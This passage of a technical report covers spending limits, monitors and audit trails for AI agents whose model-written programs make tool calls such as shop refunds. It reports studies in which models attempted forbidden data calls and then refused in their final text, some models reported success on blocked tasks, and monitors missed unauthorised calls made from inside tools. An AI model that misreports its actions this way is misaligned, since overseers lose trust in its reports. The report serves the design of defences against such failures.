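Agents completed 72.7% of ordinary tasks without LeanGuard and 68.9% when its only feedback was that a call hadn't run. When the feedback also included the broken rule and a hint, they completed 70.9%, which was not a statistically significant drop from 72.7%. In retail, though, completion fell from 73.9% to 66.0% even with the hints. A separate model simulated the confirmation screen and sometimes produced incorrect confirmations, so the tests don't show how real customers would respond.

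On DTap, a security benchmark, LeanGuard reduced the success rate of direct prompt injections from 57.9% to 5.9%. It also reduced the completion of legitimate tasks from 53.1% to 12.5%, mainly because the researchers let the agents read data but not change it. Since the agents couldn't make payments, this test doesn't show whether a payment limit would stop the right payments.

LeanGuard can also search for a permitted version of a refused call, though so far only after a run has ended. In one example, an account has used 60 of its 100 units, and the search reduces a new request from 70 to 40. With the shop's limit, the same search could reduce the $900 refund to $760, which would be within the limit but the wrong amount. LeanGuard lets developers specify which changes preserve the user's intent, so the shop could forbid any change to the amount.

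Sankar and colleagues tested the rules only on direct calls. A host could also apply them to calls from a program, because the rules depend on a call's arguments and the stored data.

### A fixed list of calls

If the host knows every permitted call in advance, it can calculate the total cost before the first payment. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) describes a system that works from such a list. The system is meant to help regulators examine an agent before its release. It runs on hardware that can produce signed evidence of what the agent did.

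A planning model first turns the user's request into an ordered list of tool calls. A second model then carries out the plan, and a monitor compares a hash (a short fingerprint of data) of each call it makes with the hash of the next call on the list. If the tool, an argument or the order differs, the hashes don't match and the monitor blocks the call.

The planner can't list the twelve order numbers and amounts before seeing the orders, so the shop would have to read the orders first, as it does when it shows the manager real values. The host could then reject the list for exceeding the $1,000 limit.

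KNOX can also stop a run after a timeout, an external signal or a set number of turns. The paper's example allows eight turns, which would quickly stop an agent that makes one refund per turn. But a program could make all 24 refund and email calls in a single turn.

Duddu and colleagues tested KNOX on 400 short scenarios covering 40 simulated services, such as email and shopping. Three models carried out the tasks, and the tools returned placeholder answers. The fixed checks on the list of calls, system calls and stop conditions made no mistakes. The language model that judged whether actions complied with privacy law was less reliable. It blocked 81.8% to 100% of the violations and allowed 90% to 96% of the lawful actions, depending on the model doing the task.

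The perfect score on stop conditions shows that KNOX stops when its rule requires it, but not that eight turns, or any other limit, is the right one. In another test of 100 cases, the monitor by itself prevented only 74% of the unauthorised system calls, because some came from inside a tool, where the monitor couldn't detect them. Restrictions in the operating system stopped the rest. A spending limit has the same weakness if a tool can make payments that the host doesn't count.

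KNOX's monitor checks one direct call at a time, and the tests included neither programs that call tools nor limits on money.

### A product that limits payments

No product seems to document a spending limit designed for calls made by model-written programs. The closest is AgentCore payments, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), which lets agents pay for resources such as data services and web content. NCFA's *AWS AgentCore Payments Brings Spending Controls To AI Agents* (2026) reports that the service became generally available on 18 August, after a preview in May.

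AWS's *Create a payment session* explains that a developer can give each payment session a time limit and an optional budget. Once the time or budget runs out, AWS denies further payments in that session. According to HKU SPACE's *Enable safe agentic payments with built-in guardrails using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments*, the service enforces these limits outside the agent's code, so they should also apply to payments made by a program the model writes, as long as the program has no other way to pay.

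Before relying on such a budget, a developer should send several payments at once when the session is close to its limit. That would show whether the service reserves money for each payment or lets simultaneous payments exceed the limit.

The budget in AWS's AgentCore payments wouldn't count the shop's refunds, though. TechInformed's *AWS lets AI agents pay through Stripe and Coinbase* describes a service that pays for online resources from a digital wallet, whereas the shop sends refunds through its own payment provider. So the shop would have to build the reservation into its own host.

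## Audit trails that record calls made by programs

A spending limit caps the shop's losses, but someone still has to find out which refunds were wrong and why they were issued. The shop therefore needs an audit trail, in which the host records what the program requested, who allowed it and what happened.

Suppose an accountant notices the $900 refund a month later. A log of only the outer call leaves most of the accountant's questions open:

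| Question | From a log of the outer call | From a log of every call |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked for the refunds? | The user of that session | The same user, linked to each refund |
| Which code ran? | The source code | The source code |
| Which calls did it make, with which arguments? | Unknown | 25 calls, with order numbers and amounts |
| Who allowed each one? | At most, who approved the program | The rule or person behind each decision |
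| What happened? | "Refunded 12 orders" | The payment provider's answer for each refund |
| What did the host refuse? | Unknown | Each refused call and the reason |

Even the line "Refunded 12 orders" may be false, because the program prints the number of late orders, not the number of successful refunds. It could print 12 even if the host had refused the seventh refund.

### A record of one refund

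Here is roughly the least that the host should keep about the $900 refund:

```
run            run_58
requested by   user_17
code           sha256:9b1f...
call number    14
parent call    exec_03
tool           refund
arguments      orderId A-1007, amount 900
policy         refunds, version 12
decision       held by the $100 rule, then allowed
decided by     manager_4
outcome        paid, provider reference pay_7731
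time           requested 10:02:11, paid 10:41:32
```

The code's hash shows whether the program that ran was the one somebody approved. Nobody can recover the program from its hash, so the host must also store the source. The parent call links the refund to the outer call, and Anthropic's feature already provides that link in its `caller` field. If the call numbers in the log jump from 13 to 15, a record is missing.

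The policy version matters because rules change. If the shop raises its limit from $100 to $1,000 next week, an investigator who knows only the current rule will wonder why the host held this refund.

The host should record reads as well as payments. The refund's record contains the amount but not its source, the list that `listOrders` returned in call 1. That list doesn't appear in the conversation when a program makes the call, so the host needs to save a copy. Otherwise, the investigator can't tell whether the shop's data contained the $900 or the program miscalculated it.

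### Approval and execution as separate events

The record above summarises several events, and the host should save each one as it occurs:

```
10:02:11   requested   refund A-1007, $900
10:02:11   held        $100 rule, policy version 12
10:41:30   approved    manager_4
10:41:31   sending     request to payment provider
10:41:32   paid        pay_7731
```

If the host crashes at 10:41:31, the log shows that the manager approved the refund and that its outcome is unknown. Cloudflare's `executing` mark and LeanGuard's reservations serve the same purpose.

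*A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) describes an assistant for an electricity grid's control room that separates approval from execution in this way. The assistant works with a computer model of the Greek transmission network. Its language model can choose among nine tools, three of which need the operator's approval. When it proposes one of those three, the host issues an approval token tied to the user, the session, the tool and its exact arguments. The token works once and expires after five minutes by default.

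The host records the use of the token and the completion of the call as separate events. It also records expired tokens and attempts to reuse a token. An investigator can therefore distinguish a call that an operator approved but that never finished from one that nobody approved.

Mylonas and colleagues ran 118 tasks five times each with their main model, for a total of 590 runs. Their test software rebuilt every executed call from the audit trail and compared it with the calls listed in the assistant's response. The records matched in all 590 runs, and no tool that needed approval ran without it. The model also proposed tools outside the permitted list 15 times, and the host blocked them all. The approval rule held in a further study of 1,416 runs across four models. When the researchers removed the layer of checks, the main model went ahead without approval in all 45 runs that required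 it.

The trail also exposed mistakes that broke no rule. In 11 runs, the model chose the wrong data or arguments, such as a forecast of electricity generation when the operator had asked about demand. Every number in those answers was genuine, but the recorded tool and arguments showed that the model had answered a different question. The $900 refund is a similar mistake, because the program correctly copied a wrong amount.

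The test software played the operator and approved the proposals, so the results don't show how carefully real operators would check them. The three tools that need approval run simulations and forecasts and don't operate the grid. The reported overhead of 12 to 16 milliseconds per request excludes the time spent writing audit records.

The assistant makes only direct calls, and its host never runs the model's output as code. The assistant also stops after five steps by default, while the refund program makes 25 calls. If a program made the calls, each record would also include the code hash and the parent call, and a token would also need to identify the run and the call number.

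The shop could make the same comparison every night, matching the host's audit trail against the payment provider's own list of refunds. A refund that appears only on the provider's list may have been made by a program that bypassed the host.

### Why the host has to write the log

The shop can't rely on the program to keep the audit trail, just as it can't rely on it to keep its own spending total. The model's account of its work isn't reliable either. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) compared what six models wrote with what the models did. In February 2026, the researchers gave the models simulated tools in fields such as finance and medicine and asked for data that the rules put off limits, often using prompts designed to get around safety training. They also made legitimate requests for comparison. The study produced 17,420 usable results in total.

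Even with instructions that stressed safety, models attempted a forbidden call and then refused in their final text in 219 cases. GPT-5.2 had the widest gap. With instructions that encouraged tool use, it had already attempted a forbidden call in 211 of the 266 cases (79%) where its final text was a refusal. In some of these cases the model may have looked at the data and then declined to reveal it, but the query would still have reached the database.

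The opposite error also occurs. Cartagena and Teixeira mention, as a preliminary observation, that some models reported success on tasks the host had blocked.

A program can make the model's account of events less accurate, because the model learns of a refused call only if the code reports the refusal. If the refund program prints "Refunded 12 orders" without mentioning a refused call, the model might tell the manager in good faith that everything went through.

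### Recording a violation without stopping it

Cartagena and Teixeira ran their scenarios in three modes. In Unmonitored mode, the models used the tools without any checks. In Observe mode, the host logged forbidden calls but let them through, and the models received no sign that they were being monitored. In Enforce mode, the host blocked forbidden calls and removed personal data from tool results.

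This separates what a model attempts from what takes effect. Under neutral instructions, the share of runs without a forbidden attempt differed by at most 2.7 percentage points between Unmonitored and Observe modes, and by at most 4.5 points between Unmonitored and Enforce. None of these differences was statistically significant, but the study could easily have missed an effect smaller than about 10 points.

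When enforcement blocked forbidden calls, the share of runs in which a model attempted one and then revealed personal data fell by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. The models did not attempt forbidden calls any less often.

If the shop ran its $100 rule in Observe mode, the host would log the $900 refund and still pay it. An alert would probably come too late to stop a fast program. A log helps people find the affected customers and fix the cause, but the shop needs an approval gate or a limit to stop the payment.

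The shop could try out the $100 rule in observe mode for a week to see how many proper refunds it would hold. In Cartagena and Teixeira's test, 3.8% of legitimate runs triggered the rules, and this false alarm rate was 14.2% for one model, DeepSeek V3.2. The log must record which mode was on, so that readers can tell the calls a rule would have held from the calls it did hold.

The study covers direct calls and applies its rules to each call separately. Cartagena and Teixeira cite earlier research in which attackers combined individually harmless calls into a harmful sequence and succeeded more than 90% of the time. A program can carry out such a sequence in one run. Because every record contains the run's identifier, an investigator can at least reconstruct the sequence, even if no single call broke a rule.

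### From the user's request to the outcome

The records described so far explain what happened to a call. But the manager asked for refunds in ordinary language, so the investigator also needs to know how the system interpreted the request. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) connects that interpretation to the call with a certificate, a short-lived record of what the request permits. The certificate lists the allowed types of action, the records they may affect and any limits on their effects.

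Their host checks each proposed call against the certificate and links everything in one chain:

```
request → certificate → policy → tool list → call → decision → outcome
```

For the refund program, the certificate might permit one refund per late order, up to $100. The log would then show whether the $900 got through because the certificate set no limit on amounts or because the host failed to enforce the limit. All 25 calls would share that certificate, so one mistake in it could affect every refund.

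Zhu and Wang's tests show that this can happen. They ran 34 invented tasks three times with each of three models, for 306 trials. In 198 of these, the request was ambiguous or an attack was under way. The host carried out no harmful action, but in 40 of the 198 it accepted a draft that went beyond the user's request. In 24 of those 40, the certificate's limit was missing or weak, and the draft contained a larger amount than the user had asked for.

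Their log entries must therefore distinguish accepted drafts from completed actions. A count of completed actions would be zero and omit all 40 drafts, any of which a tired manager might later approve.

The system also completed none of the 108 ordinary trials by itself, although 36 produced a draft for review. The researchers didn't run the same models without certificates, so the trials don't show how much of the safety came from certificates rather than the host's other checks. All the calls went through the host one at a time, and no program made any of them.

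### Detecting later changes to the log

Someone who wants to hide the $900 refund could edit the log. Hash chaining makes such edits detectable by including the previous entry's hash in the calculation of the next one. If eₙ is the nth entry and H is the hash function:

```
hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, eₙ)
```

If someone changes 900 to 90 in one entry, that entry's recalculated hash no longer matches the stored one. If they also change the stored hash, the next entry's hash no longer matches. To hide the edit, they have to recalculate every hash from that point to the end of the log.

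Anyone who controls the host can alter an entry and recalculate the hashes that follow, because the calculation needs no secret. They can also delete the last few entries, since the remaining hashes still match. The usual remedy is to send the latest hash regularly to a separate system that the host can't alter. With hourly updates, an intruder can rewrite at most the last hour of entries without detection.

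Zhu and Wang tested such a chain, but stored it only on the host itself. They say a production version would still need signed or externally anchored records, among other features.

A chain also can't show that an entry was true when the host wrote it. If the payment tool reports success for a payment that failed, the chain preserves the false report. It can't reveal a payment that was never logged either, so the comparison with the provider's list is still necessary.

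When a program sends twelve refunds at once, the results may arrive in any order, so the host must match each result to its refund by run and call number, not by position in the log. The host must also add entries one at a time, because each entry in a chain needs exactly one predecessor.

### Keeping secrets and personal data out

An audit trail can leak data, because more people may be able to read it than can use the payment system. The payment key is easy to leave out because the host records the program's request before adding the key. Private data is harder to leave out because it may be in the call's arguments, as when the text of an email includes a customer's delivery note.

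Zhu and Wang recommend recording certificate identifiers and hashes, not necessarily the user's own words. An investigator who has the original request can check it against the hash, while other readers of the log don't see the text.

A plain hash only weakly protects data that people can guess. Someone with a list of the shop's customers could hash every email address and look for matches in the log. A keyed hash prevents this as long as the person reading the log doesn't have the secret key.

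If the shop hashed everything, nobody scanning the log would notice that one refund was for $900. The shop could record order numbers and amounts unhashed, use keyed hashes for email addresses, and keep full messages in a separate store that few people can open. If a customer's data must be deleted, the shop can delete it from that store without breaking the chain.

The source code can also contain customer data. The original refund program has none, but the version that shows the manager real values has every order number and amount written into it, and a model might add names and addresses. The main log should therefore hold the program's hash, and the restricted store should hold the source.

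### What OpenTelemetry records

Companies that already monitor their software may want to use OpenTelemetry for these records. Its basic unit is the span, a timed record of one operation. A span can have a parent span, so a host can record the outer call as one span and the program's 25 calls as its children.

OpenTelemetry also publishes conventions for naming the data that AI systems produce. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists the changes to them. Version 1.38 added tool definitions and details of tool calls, 1.39 added conventions for MCP, and 1.41 required the name of each `execute_tool` span to include the tool's name. None of the listed changes distinguishes calls made by programs from direct ones or adds a hash of the code. An inner call therefore seems to be linked to the outer one through OpenTelemetry's general parent field.

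That link may not appear automatically. The program's request crosses the bridge as a message, and unless the bridge or the host attaches the outer call's span to that message, the refund may appear as an unrelated operation. A developer can check by running a program that makes two calls and looking at the trace. The host can add its own fields to record the missing information.

The conventions are also still changing. OpenTelemetry's *Generative AI semantic conventions* now contains only a notice that the conventions have moved to a separate repository. An older page, *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, lists the status of its model-call span as "Development". A team that builds its audit searches on names from these conventions may have to rewrite the searches later.

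Monitoring systems also often keep only a sample of traces to save money. That is fine for measuring speed, but the sample might leave out the $900 refund. The shop should therefore write a complete audit trail first and send a copy to its monitoring system. (Claude Code's Code Mode, as noted, won't start with OpenTelemetry export on.)

### The legal duty to keep logs

The EU's AI Act will require some of these records. High-risk systems must be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. Companies that supply or use these systems must generally keep any logs they control for at least six months.

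These duties haven't started yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amendment had postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Under the amendment, the rules apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

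Mylonas and colleagues note that the high-risk category includes safety components in the management of electricity supply, so it could cover a control-room assistant, though probably not an agent that refunds late deliveries. The Act doesn't specify a record for every tool call, but a company would find it hard to trace a high-risk system's mistakes from a log that contained only the outer call.
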